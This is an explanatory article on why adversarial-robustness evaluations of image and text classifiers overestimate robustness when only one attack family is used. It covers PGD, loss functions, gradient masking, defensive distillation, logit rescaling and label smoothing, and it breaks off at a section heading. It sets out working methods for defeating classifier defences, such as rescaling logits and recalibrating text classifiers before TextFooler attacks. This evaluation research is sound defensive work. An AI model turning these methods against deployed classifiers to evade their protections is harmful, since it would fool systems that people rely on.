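# Why adversarial robustness looks higher when it is tested with only one family of attacks

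## Robust accuracy and what an attack can show

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to cause a mistake. In the classic case, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph as a cat, but will often mislabel it after an attacker changes every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. By 2021 they had published more than 3,000 papers on the subject, but Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues complained in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, that it was often unclear which defences improved robustness and which only made the usual attacks fail.

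Researchers measure robustness by attacking a model and counting the inputs it still gets right. The count depends on the attacks as well as the model, so a fragile model can get a high score if all the attacks share a weakness.

### One image, three classes

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and answers with the class whose logit is highest. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

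$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model with three classes is given a photograph of a cat and computes the logits 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for truck. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. An attacker then adjusts the pixels until the logits are 1.2, 1.5 and −1.0. The probabilities become 40.6%, 54.9% and 4.5%, and the model predicts "dog".

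Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on how much the pixel values changed. The threat model defines in advance which changes the attacker may make. In the most studied threat model, no pixel value may change by more than a limit ε. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

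Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model $f$ classifies correctly under every change δ that the threat model allows:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\big]$$

Robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly because it depends on every allowed change to each image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a limit of 8/255 leaves up to 17 whole-number values for each of them, so nobody can try every combination. Cleverer exact methods do not solve this, because the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note. Researchers therefore run an attack, which tries particular changes to each image, and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. An image that withstands every allowed change also withstands the ones the attack tried, so the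 measured figure is always at least as high as the true robust accuracy.

If a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 test images before any attack, and an attack breaks 400 of those, the measured robust accuracy is 50%. If 120 of the remaining 500 images have adversarial examples that the attack missed, the true robust accuracy is at most 38%, but a reader can't tell this from the 50% figure alone.

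Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) pointed out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one working method to show that a defence fails, whereas a defender has to show that no method can work. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) compared a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. If the proof is flawed, the theorem may still be true, but the proof gives no reason to believe it. In their view, we should start by assuming that any new defence is not robust.

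A model's measured robust accuracy can be far higher than its true robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call this gap the model's "obscurity" to an attack, defined as its true worst-case loss minus the loss the attack causes. They re-tested two defences without changing the models. The accuracy of PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, fell from 75% in the original kind of evaluation to below 10%. The accuracy of a denoising defence for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, fell from 75% to zero.

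A single adversarial example does not overturn a claim of, say, 50% robust accuracy. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) points out that such a claim already allows for failures. A critic therefore has to break more of the test set than the claim allows.

Certified methods prove, for particular inputs, that no allowed change alters the model's prediction. The share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified in this way is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. The lower bound is often far below the true value, especially for models not trained for certification.

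### What the attack tries to increase

Misclassification is a yes-or-no matter, and a yes-or-no outcome gives a search no slope to climb. Attacks therefore raise a stand-in quantity, the loss, that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class $y$:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

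The main alternative is the margin loss, often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner:

$$M(x,y) = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

The attack raises the cat photograph's cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.90 and its margin loss from −1.0 to 0.3. Only the margin loss shows directly whether the attack succeeded, because it is positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest logit.

Cross-entropy can be higher for an altered image that the model classifies correctly than for one it misclassifies. Suppose another change to the same photograph produces logits of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The cross-entropy is 1.03, higher than the 0.90 of the successful attack, yet the model still classifies the image as "cat". With ten classes, any cross-entropy between 0.69 and 2.30 can occur with either a right or a wrong answer. An attack can therefore steadily increase the loss without causing a misclassification.

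The difference between these cases lies in how widely the model spreads its probabilities. Prediction entropy measures that spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all classes are equally likely. The model's prediction for the unaltered cat photograph has an entropy of 0.71, against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. Entropy can change without any change in robustness. Multiplying every logit by ten doesn't change the model's answer to any image, so its adversarial examples stay the same. But the probability of "cat" rises from 70.5% to more than 99.99%, and the entropy falls almost to zero. Any attack whose success depends on the spread of the probabilities can therefore give different scores to two equally robust models.

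### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to climb the loss is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack of the field. (Despite the name, the attack goes uphill on the loss.) Each step updates the change δ by the rule

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(x+\delta^{(t)},\,y\big)\Big)$$

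PGD starts from the original image or from a random point within the limit. It computes the gradient of the loss $L$, which gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and how steeply. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by the same step size α. Because the limit applies to each pixel separately, a small step raises the loss most when every pixel moves the full distance in its own best direction. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has gone too far to the edge of the allowed range. With a limit of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel of brightness 100 that keeps moving upwards goes through 102, 104 and 106 to 108, and stays there.

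The attack repeats this for a set number of steps and often restarts from several random points. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a typical recent protocol. It attacks the cross-entropy loss from three random starts, takes 20 steps from each, with every step a quarter of the limit, and counts the worst result for each image.

More PGD steps help less than one might expect, because a run that fails on an image often ends up in a loop. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, where some runs bounced between two points on the edge of the allowed range. With a fixed step size and no randomness in the model, the next step depends only on the current point, so a run that returns to an earlier point will repeat itself. Their version of PGD stops at the first repetition and gives exactly the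 same result for every image, in some cases with 96% less computation. An evaluation that uses a thousand steps may therefore have tested only a few dozen distinct points for each image that the attack failed on.

PGD is still a reasonable attack. Doldo and colleagues also report that on ImageNet models, plain PGD typically gives a robust accuracy within 1% of the figure from RobustBench's combination of attacks, which takes more compute. The upper bound is sometimes tight, but it is difficult to know when.

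### Misleading gradients and adversarial training

PGD relies on the gradient at each point to lead it towards an adversarial example. Gradient masking is any property of a model that makes its gradients a poor guide to adversarial examples that do exist. The gradients may be zero, noisy, or point in a useless direction. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plots the loss around an image and shows a spiky surface with many local minima. Random preprocessing caused part of the spikiness. With the randomness fixed, the surface was much smoother, though a sizeable local minimum remained. A designer can introduce masking by accident and then mistake PGD's failure for robustness.

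The best-known defence that does not seem to depend on masking is adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked inputs until it learns to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between the model's parameters θ and the attacker:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. A CIFAR-10 model trained this way classified 46% of test images correctly under PGD. Athalye and colleagues also attacked this defence and did not overturn its claims, although they circumvented most of the other defences they examined.

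Researchers often use the same attack to train and test a model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warned that a model can overfit to the attack it trained on, for example by masking its gradients, and that testing with that attack is then likely to overestimate robustness. They added that this holds even for an attack reputed to be the strongest available, because training has tuned the model against that specific attack.

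### When ten attacks are one test

Using more attacks helps most when they fail on different images. Suppose each of ten attacks misses 30% of the vulnerable images. If the misses were independent, the ten together would miss about six in every million vulnerable images. If all ten fail for the same reason, and so miss the same images, they would still miss 30%.

An attack family, then, is a group of attacks that share the features that decide success or failure. Five choices describe an attack well enough to judge this:

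| Choice | Ordinary PGD | A different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Raise the cross-entropy loss | Raise the margin loss |
| Search method | Signed gradient steps of fixed size | Try random changes and keep those that help |
| Target class | Any wrong class | Each wrong class in turn |
| Starting points | The original image or random points near it | An image that the model already misclassifies |
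| Access to the model | Gradients | Predicted probabilities or labels only |

Most of this list follows the building blocks that *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) uses to assemble attacks automatically. Access means what the attack uses, which may be less than the attacker could have. A tester with full access to a model can still run an attack that ignores the gradients, and has good reason to if the gradients may be misleading. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) instead divides gradient attacks into those that try to cause the greatest error within a fixed limit and those that look for the smallest change that fools the model. That division is useful for comparing attacks, but masked gradients can defeat both kinds.

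Ten versions of PGD with different step counts, step sizes and random seeds are the same in all five choices that matter here. Carlini and colleagues give the example of the Basic Iterative Method, which is nearly identical to PGD except for the random start, so running both adds little. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a deliberately small comparison for students, still includes both PGD and the Fast Gradient Sign Method to avoid relying on a single attack, although the Fast Gradient Sign Method is one full-sized PGD step from the original image. Even a lot of effort within one family can still overestimate robustness. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), one adversarially trained model's robust accuracy was more than 22 percentage points higher under a version labelled PGD-100k than under a different kind of attack.

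Mądry and colleagues once made a serious argument that PGD would be enough. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima, which would make PGD a "universal" adversary among such attacks. But these were cross-entropy values, and restarts can consistently reach similar cross-entropy values while missing adversarial examples that another loss would find. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later ran several versions of PGD on 43 models. The version that most often did best left an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the margin loss, although both attacks use only gradients.

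The choice of loss function can affect how well an attack works. AttackBench tested two implementations of the same improved PGD attack on ImageNet, and they scored 39% and 97%, where 100% means matching the best pooled result of all the tested attacks. The weaker implementation used cross-entropy and the stronger one used a loss based on ratios of logit differences, although other differences in the code may have contributed.

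A new loss does not always make a new family. If PGD fails because cross-entropy rewards the wrong changes, the margin loss removes the cause, and the second attack is a different test. If PGD fails because the loss surface around the image is very jagged, a gradient search on the margin loss will probably get stuck as well. Both losses also depend on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein note that extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradients of the margin loss too. Whether two attacks belong to one family therefore depends partly on the model under test, and a tester has to ask why the first attack failed before counting the second as new evidence. Fixed combinations such as AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, reduce the risk of overestimating robustness but do not remove it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, observe that a high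 score under AutoAttack may still mean either a strong defence or a weak attack. Adaptive attacks, which testers design with knowledge of the particular defence, reduce the risk further.

### A different problem with a similar name

Researchers who criticise evaluations for covering a "single attack type" often mean a single kind of permitted change, such as small changes to every pixel, rather than a single family of attack methods. Dai and colleagues use the phrase this way in a position paper that urges the field to look beyond one kind of change. This objection concerns the scope of a claim, because a model may really be robust to small changes spread over the whole image and still fail when an attacker alters a handful of pixels drastically or rotates the picture.

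If a paper claims 50% robust accuracy at a limit of 8/255, a critic can disprove the claim by staying within that limit and driving accuracy down to 30%. A critic who instead rotates the test images and drives accuracy down to 10% shows only that the claim covers less than a user might hope. Carlini and colleagues stress that an attack outside the stated threat model can be important research but does not break the defence. Adding rotations to a test suite therefore does not correct an inflated PGD figure for 8/255.

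## Overconfident predictions and vanishing gradients

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss almost vanishes when a model is nearly certain of its answer. That certainty is weak evidence of robustness, because scaling up all the logits produces it without changing any of the model's answers. PGD can therefore stall on a model that is easy to fool.

### Where the gradient goes

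The cross-entropy loss is $-z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating the first term with respect to the pixels gives $-\nabla_x z_y$. Differentiating the logarithm gives the gradient of every logit, each weighted by $e^{z_j}$ divided by the whole sum, which is the probability $p_j$. Together:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

For the cat photograph, with probabilities of 70.5% for cat, 25.9% for dog and 3.5% for truck, the weights are −0.295, 0.259 and 0.035 respectively. A step up this gradient lowers the cat logit and raises the other two, mainly the dog logit.

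The weights of the wrong classes add up to $1-p_y$, so every weight in the formula approaches zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so in exact arithmetic a gradient of 10⁻⁴⁰ would work as well as a gradient of 10. But computers can round very small gradients to zero.

### Ten classes in 32-bit arithmetic

Neural networks commonly compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. Suppose a ten-class model gives the correct class a logit of 20 and each of the other nine a logit of 0. Each wrong class then has a probability of 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, and the correct class has about 0.99999998. The nearest 32-bit numbers are 0.99999994 and 1, so the computer rounds this probability to 1, and the weight $p_y-1$ becomes exactly zero.

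The wrong-class weights stay above zero because floating-point numbers are much closer together near zero than near 1. PGD therefore still gets a gradient, but it lacks the correct-class term. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the correct logit by 3 and each of the nine wrong logits by 1. The attacker should darken that pixel, because doing so lowers the correct logit more than the wrong ones. But the computed gradient contains only the wrong-class terms, which are all positive, so PGD brightens the pixel.

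At larger margins these terms also round to zero. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and $e^{-104}$ is less than half of that. Above a margin of roughly 104, the whole gradient is therefore zero and PGD stays where it started.

| Margin over each wrong class | Stored weight of the correct class | Stored weight of each wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
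| 110 | 0 | 0 |
| 20, after dividing the logits by 10 | −0.549 | 0.061 |
| 110, after dividing the logits by 10 | −0.00015 | 0.000017 |

Dividing the logits by 10 changes none of the model's answers, so the attacker can rescale a private copy, search for adversarial examples there, and use them against the deployed model.

Rescaling the logits also changes how the gradient divides its weight among the wrong classes. If two of them have logits 10 apart, the higher one has about 22,000 times the weight of the lower. Dividing the logits by 10 reduces that ratio to 2.7. The gradient after rescaling can therefore point in a different direction from the gradient that exact arithmetic would give for the original logits.

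### A gap of 39 points

Croce and Hein found this failure in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, which classifies 81.30% of unattacked test images correctly. They attacked it with Auto-PGD, their version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, at a perturbation limit of 0.031 (just under 8/255). Accuracy fell only to 79.67% when Auto-PGD used the cross-entropy loss, but it fell to 40.22% under the full set of four attacks in AutoAttack.

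To find the cause, they ran 100 steps of ordinary PGD on 1,000 test images, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. Rescaling alone brought the measured accuracy much closer to the true one. Dividing by 10 is not enough for this model, though. Yu and Xu, in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, plotted its margins and found that they reach the thousands, so a tenth of a typical margin is still well above 104.

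Atzmon and colleagues reported 43.17%, about three points above the AutoAttack figure. They would have reported 79.67% if they had relied on cross-entropy alone.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known early case is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed as a general protection against adversarial examples. It uses a softmax with a temperature $T$:

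$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, such as 100, and then trains a second network of the same size, at the same temperature, to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The defender then deploys the second network at temperature 1. On one network that Papernot and colleagues tested, the attack's success rate fell from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed the improvement to distillation reducing the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰.

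A reduction that large should have raised doubts about the attack. During training the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. When the temperature is then set to 1, the logits are no longer scaled down. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the absolute values of the logits for each image add up to an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

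They then divided the logits by $T$ again before the softmax and made two smaller changes to the attack. The attack was targeted, meaning it had to produce one chosen wrong class. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it succeeded on 96.4% of images against the distilled network, compared with 0.45% for the original attack. The modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, so distillation had not made the digits harder to attack.

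In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) that the defence also stopped the Fast Gradient Sign Method. That attack uses the same gradient, so the result was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be. Carlini and Wagner explained in a longer study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), that this gradient is almost always zero on a distilled network.

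Rounding alone does not explain two other results in the longer study. Dividing the logits by $T$ did not make the Fast Gradient Sign Method work again, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why. An older attack also failed, even though it used the logits directly, where no gradient vanishes. It gave equal weight to changes in every logit, so it would reject a pixel that raised the target class's logit by 10 if the same pixel raised the least likely class's logit by 15. Logits a hundred times larger made this flaw much worse. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried. Two of the defence's inventors accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could now evade it.

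Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) give a recent example in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*. They trained image classifiers at various softmax temperatures and attacked them all at temperature 1. Under 20-step PGD, a CIFAR-10 network trained at temperature 1 had 0% accuracy, while one trained at temperature 100 had 94.29%, less than a percentage point below its accuracy on unattacked images. The second network's accuracy was only 37.32% under an attack that used the margin loss.

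Xuan and colleagues regard this as a real gain in robustness and argue that attacking at temperature 1 leaves the gradients at full strength. But training at temperature 100 and attacking at 1 also enlarged the logits in defensive distillation, so the PGD figure probably reflects vanished gradients. Attacking the network at its training temperature would test this directly. Even 37.32% may be too high, because the margin-loss attack that produced it was not strong. It left 19.19% on the network trained at temperature 1, which PGD had broken completely.

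### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The margin loss contains no exponentials, which protects it from this kind of rounding at ordinary scales. It still grows with the logits, however. Croce and Hein removed that dependence with the Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR, loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the margin loss, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference, and multiplying every logit by a positive number scales both differences equally, so the ratio stays the same in either case. The unaltered cat photograph, with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0, has a DLR loss of −1/3, and it would have the same loss with logits of 20, 10 and −10, or of 7, 6 and 4. After the successful attack described earlier, with logits of 1.2, 1.5 and −1.0,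 the loss is 0.12. Like the margin loss, the DLR loss is positive only for a misclassified image.

On the 43 models that Croce and Hein used to compare losses, Auto-PGD with the DLR loss reduced average robust accuracy to 48.53%, about a point lower than with the margin loss. On individual models, the gap was sometimes much larger. The margin loss left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower. In the larger comparison, the targeted version of DLR in AutoAttack came within 12 points of the best attack on every model, whereas cross-entropy was 89 points off on one model.

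DLR does not help when the gradient is misleading for other reasons. Xiao and colleagues built a classifier whose output jumps abruptly as the pixels change. Its accuracy was 32.34% under Auto-PGD with targeted DLR and 20.44% under Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients. A longer run of Square Attack on 500 images reduced accuracy to 8.0%.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studies classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot, a task with only two classes. The models were not designed to resist attack, yet one of them, a ResNet-20 trained on simple marks, gave a zero gradient at PGD's first step for all 1,000 ordinary bubbles tested, with its confidence stored as exactly 1. A small convolutional network also gave a zero gradient for all 500 filled bubbles, but for none of the empty ones. The standard DLR loss needs at least three classes,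 but a version modified for two avoided the zero gradients.

Switching to DLR can expose a weak defence even when we don't know why cross-entropy failed. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) describes a training method that masks parts of the input. The resulting models strongly resisted standard gradient attacks, but their accuracy under Auto-PGD with DLR was close to zero. It is unclear whether overconfidence explains the difference.

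Some defenders now change the scale of the logits on purpose. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies them by a new random factor for each query. This is meant to stop attackers who cannot compute gradients and must judge each attempt by the probabilities the model returns. The random factor can make a useful change to the input look useless, or the reverse, but it does not remove any adversarial examples.

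In principle, such an attacker could cancel the random factor by computing DLR from the returned probabilities. The logarithms of these probabilities are the scaled logits minus a constant, and neither the scaling nor the constant changes DLR. If the attacker sees the probabilities of all the classes to enough digits, the DLR value is therefore the same whatever factor the defender drew. This would not work with two classes, or if the model returned only its predicted class.

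### Text classifiers that only look robust

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) showed that the overconfidence behind vanishing gradients also defeats attacks that search by trial and error instead of using gradients. The paper tested text classifiers, including one that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Attacks such as TextFooler replace words in a review and measure how the predicted probability changes. If the probability stays near 100% whichever words are replaced, the attack has no information about which replacements brought it closer to changing the label.

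Raina and colleagues first produced the effect deliberately, by dividing a trained model's logits by a very small temperature. The model gave the same answers, but its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.82% to 54.35%. Then, acting as the attacker, they used reviews with known labels to find the temperature at which the model's probabilities best fitted the correct answers, and ran TextFooler on this recalibrated copy. When they fed the resulting adversarial reviews to the original model, its accuracy was again 17.82%.

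Training can also make a model overconfident by accident. The adversarial training method DDi-AT produced models that were almost always close to 100% confident. Raina and colleagues traced this to a step that normalises the gradients during training, and got the same result when they added that step to other training methods.

| Model | No attack | TextFooler | TextFooler after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
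| Ordinary training | 88.96% | 17.82% | – |
| Ordinary training, logits enlarged afterwards | 88.96% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| Ordinary training with normalised gradients | 88.56% | 47.22% | 18.79% |
| DDi-AT | 87.90% | 56.54% | 18.36% |
| PGD-based adversarial training with normalised gradients | 88.59% | 58.02% | 17.73% |

The overconfident models showed large gains under TextFooler and two other attacks, but the gains nearly disappeared after recalibration. A fourth attack, BAE, was much less affected. It left the ordinary model at 31.39% and the one with enlarged logits at 37.71%. The first three attacks change text in different ways, since one alters characters and the others swap words, but all three depend on changes in the predicted probability. If attacks are grouped by shared weaknesses, these three belong to one family for these models.

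Recalibration worked less well on a model that Raina and colleagues had made extremely underconfident. For that model, they had to search directly for the temperature that made the attack most successful, which takes many more queries. Testers of underconfident image models have likewise scaled the logits up rather than down. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), for example, multiplies them by 10 in its attack.

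High-temperature training did make the text classifiers somewhat more robust. Raina and colleagues trained a model at temperature 200 and recalibrated it before the attack. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 26.83%, compared with 18.79% for the same method at temperature 1, while its ordinary accuracy was about one point lower. Part of the gain that Xuan and colleagues found for image classifiers could also be real, but their accuracy rose from 0% to 94%, far more than the 8-point gain for text.

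### How much floating-point error explains

No fixed divisor suits every model, and the margin changes as an attack proceeds. Yu and Xu therefore divide the logits by the current margin before each step, which always sets the margin to about 1. They call this loss MIFPE, for minimising the impact of floating-point errors. On the model by Atzmon and colleagues, 100 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 79.12% with cross-entropy and to 40.06% with MIFPE. The strongest known attacks, which take at least 4,900 steps, reduced it to 39.77%.

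Higher precision would not have solved the problem, because this model's margins are large enough to make the gradient zero even in 64-bit arithmetic. Yu and Xu calculate that the gradient becomes zero at a margin of 16.64 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.28 in 32-bit and 744.44 in 64-bit. (Their 32-bit figure is slightly below 104 because they stop at the smallest number the format can hold.)

MIFPE also helps on models whose margins are too small to make gradients vanish. For example, it lowered the measured accuracy from 55.21% to 53.22% on a model trained with TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, whose margins stay below 10. Yu and Xu attribute such gains to smaller rounding errors, which they say matter most when an image is close to being misclassified.

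Their own test on the TRADES model casts doubt on that explanation, because PGD gave nearly the same result in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. A 64-bit number holds about sixteen significant digits, so if rounding were the main obstacle, the extra digits should have removed most of it. A more likely reason is that rescaling changes the weights of the wrong classes, which changes the direction of the attack.

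Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, tried to derive the best scale instead of fixing the margin at 1. They define the relative error as the rounding error divided by the size of the gradient term that matters most to the attack. Suppose an untargeted attack has not yet succeeded, and multiply the logits by $c$. The size of that term is then proportional to

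$$c\,(1-p_{\max})$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability after scaling. If $c$ is very small, the product is small as well. If $c$ is large, $1-p_{\max}$ shrinks exponentially. The best scale lies in between, and it depends on all the logits. Their loss, T-MIFPE, recalculates it before every step, with different formulas for targeted and untargeted attacks and for images that the attack has or has not yet broken.

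They compared the losses using 100 steps of PGD for each. A selection of the CIFAR-10 results shows how uneven the benefit is:

| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
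| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

T-MIFPE improved on cross-entropy by 0.6 to 3.2 points on the CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, except for the model by Atzmon and colleagues. Its advantage over MIFPE on the CIFAR-10 models was at most 0.2 points, and it did slightly worse than MIFPE on two ImageNet models. The new theory therefore adds little to the measured results, and most of the benefit comes from rescaling itself.

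The margin loss and DLR did worse than cross-entropy on the last two models in the table. Yu and Xu suggest that these losses waste information because they use only two or three logits, while a rescaled cross-entropy uses all ten. Rescaling can still miss many adversarial examples, as it did on the model from MMA training, a method that tries to enlarge each image's distance from misclassification. All five losses left that model with an accuracy of 47% or more, and AutoAttack found adversarial examples for another 7% of the test images.

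## Label smoothing, high-entropy predictions and conflicting gradients

PGD can fail when a model is so overconfident that the gradient vanishes, and also when its predictions are too evenly spread. Label smoothing, a common training technique for preventing overconfidence, can flatten the predicted probabilities so much that PGD pushes the image in an unhelpful direction. A smoothed model can then score far higher under PGD than an adversarially trained one, even if almost every test image has an adversarial example within the perturbation limit.

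### How smoothing limits the margin

Ordinary training sets a target probability of 100% for the correct class and 0% for the others. Softmax never gives a class exactly zero, so training can always lower the loss a little by pushing the correct logit further above the rest. Label smoothing sets a target the model can reach by taking a share $\alpha$ of the probability from the correct class and dividing it equally among all $K$ classes. The target is then $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ for the correct class and $\alpha/K$ for each wrong one.

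Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, rewrote the training loss in terms of $M_i = z_y - z_i$, the margin of the correct logit over the logit of wrong class $i$:

$$L = \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i\neq y} M_i + \log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y} e^{-M_i}\Big)$$

The second term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which falls as the margins grow. The first term rises with them. For the margin over one wrong class $u$, the derivative is

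$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial M_u} = \frac{\alpha}{K} - p_u$$

Training widens this margin while $p_u$ is above its target of $\alpha/K$ and narrows it once $p_u$ has dropped below. Without smoothing, α is zero, the derivative is always negative and the margin has no upper limit. With smoothing, the margins all settle at the same value:

$$m = \log\Big(1+\frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

With ten classes and α = 0.9, the targets are 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each wrong class. The margin is log(0.19/0.09), or about 0.75. A prediction that matches the targets has an entropy of 2.27, against a maximum of 2.30. The logits that Fu and colleagues measured fit the formula well:

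| Smoothing α | Margin from the formula | Measured range of the logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | −5 to 15 |
| 0.1 | 4.51 | −0.55 to 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | −0.30 to 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 |

The model trained with α = 0.9 classified 94.74% of unattacked CIFAR-10 test images correctly, even though a probability of 19% looks little better than a guess among ten classes. The same network trained without smoothing classified 95.44% correctly. The high entropy comes from the training targets and is a poor indicator of how often the model is wrong.

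### Nine rivals at once

When the probabilities match these targets, the cross-entropy gradient gives the correct class a weight of −0.81 and each of the nine wrong classes a weight of 0.09. This can be written as

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = 0.81\Big(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i\neq y}\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\Big)$$

PGD therefore raises the average of the nine wrong logits relative to the correct one, although only one of them has to exceed the correct logit to cause a misclassification. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the dog logit by 4, lowers each of the other eight wrong logits by 1 and doesn't change the cat logit. To turn "cat" into "dog", the attacker should brighten the pixel. But the changes to the nine wrong logits add up to −4, so PGD darkens it.

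An ordinary model might instead give 71% to cat, 25% to dog and 0.5% to each of the others. The dog logit would then have fifty times the weight of any other wrong class's logit, and PGD would brighten the pixel.

The weights stay nearly even as the attack proceeds. If only the dog logit rises, it equals the cat logit after an increase of 0.75, and any further increase changes the model's answer. At that point dog has a weight of 0.17, the other eight wrong classes together have 0.65, and the cross-entropy has risen only from 1.66 to 1.76. If the attack instead brings all ten logits almost level, with cat still slightly ahead, the cross-entropy rises more, to nearly 2.30, but the answer is still "cat".

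The margin loss can fail here too. It targets the wrong class with the highest logit, but in a heavily smoothed model the wrong logits are almost equal, so which one is highest is close to accidental. The attack may target a class that no allowed change can reach, or switch from one class to another between steps.

### One model, scores from 75% to 0%

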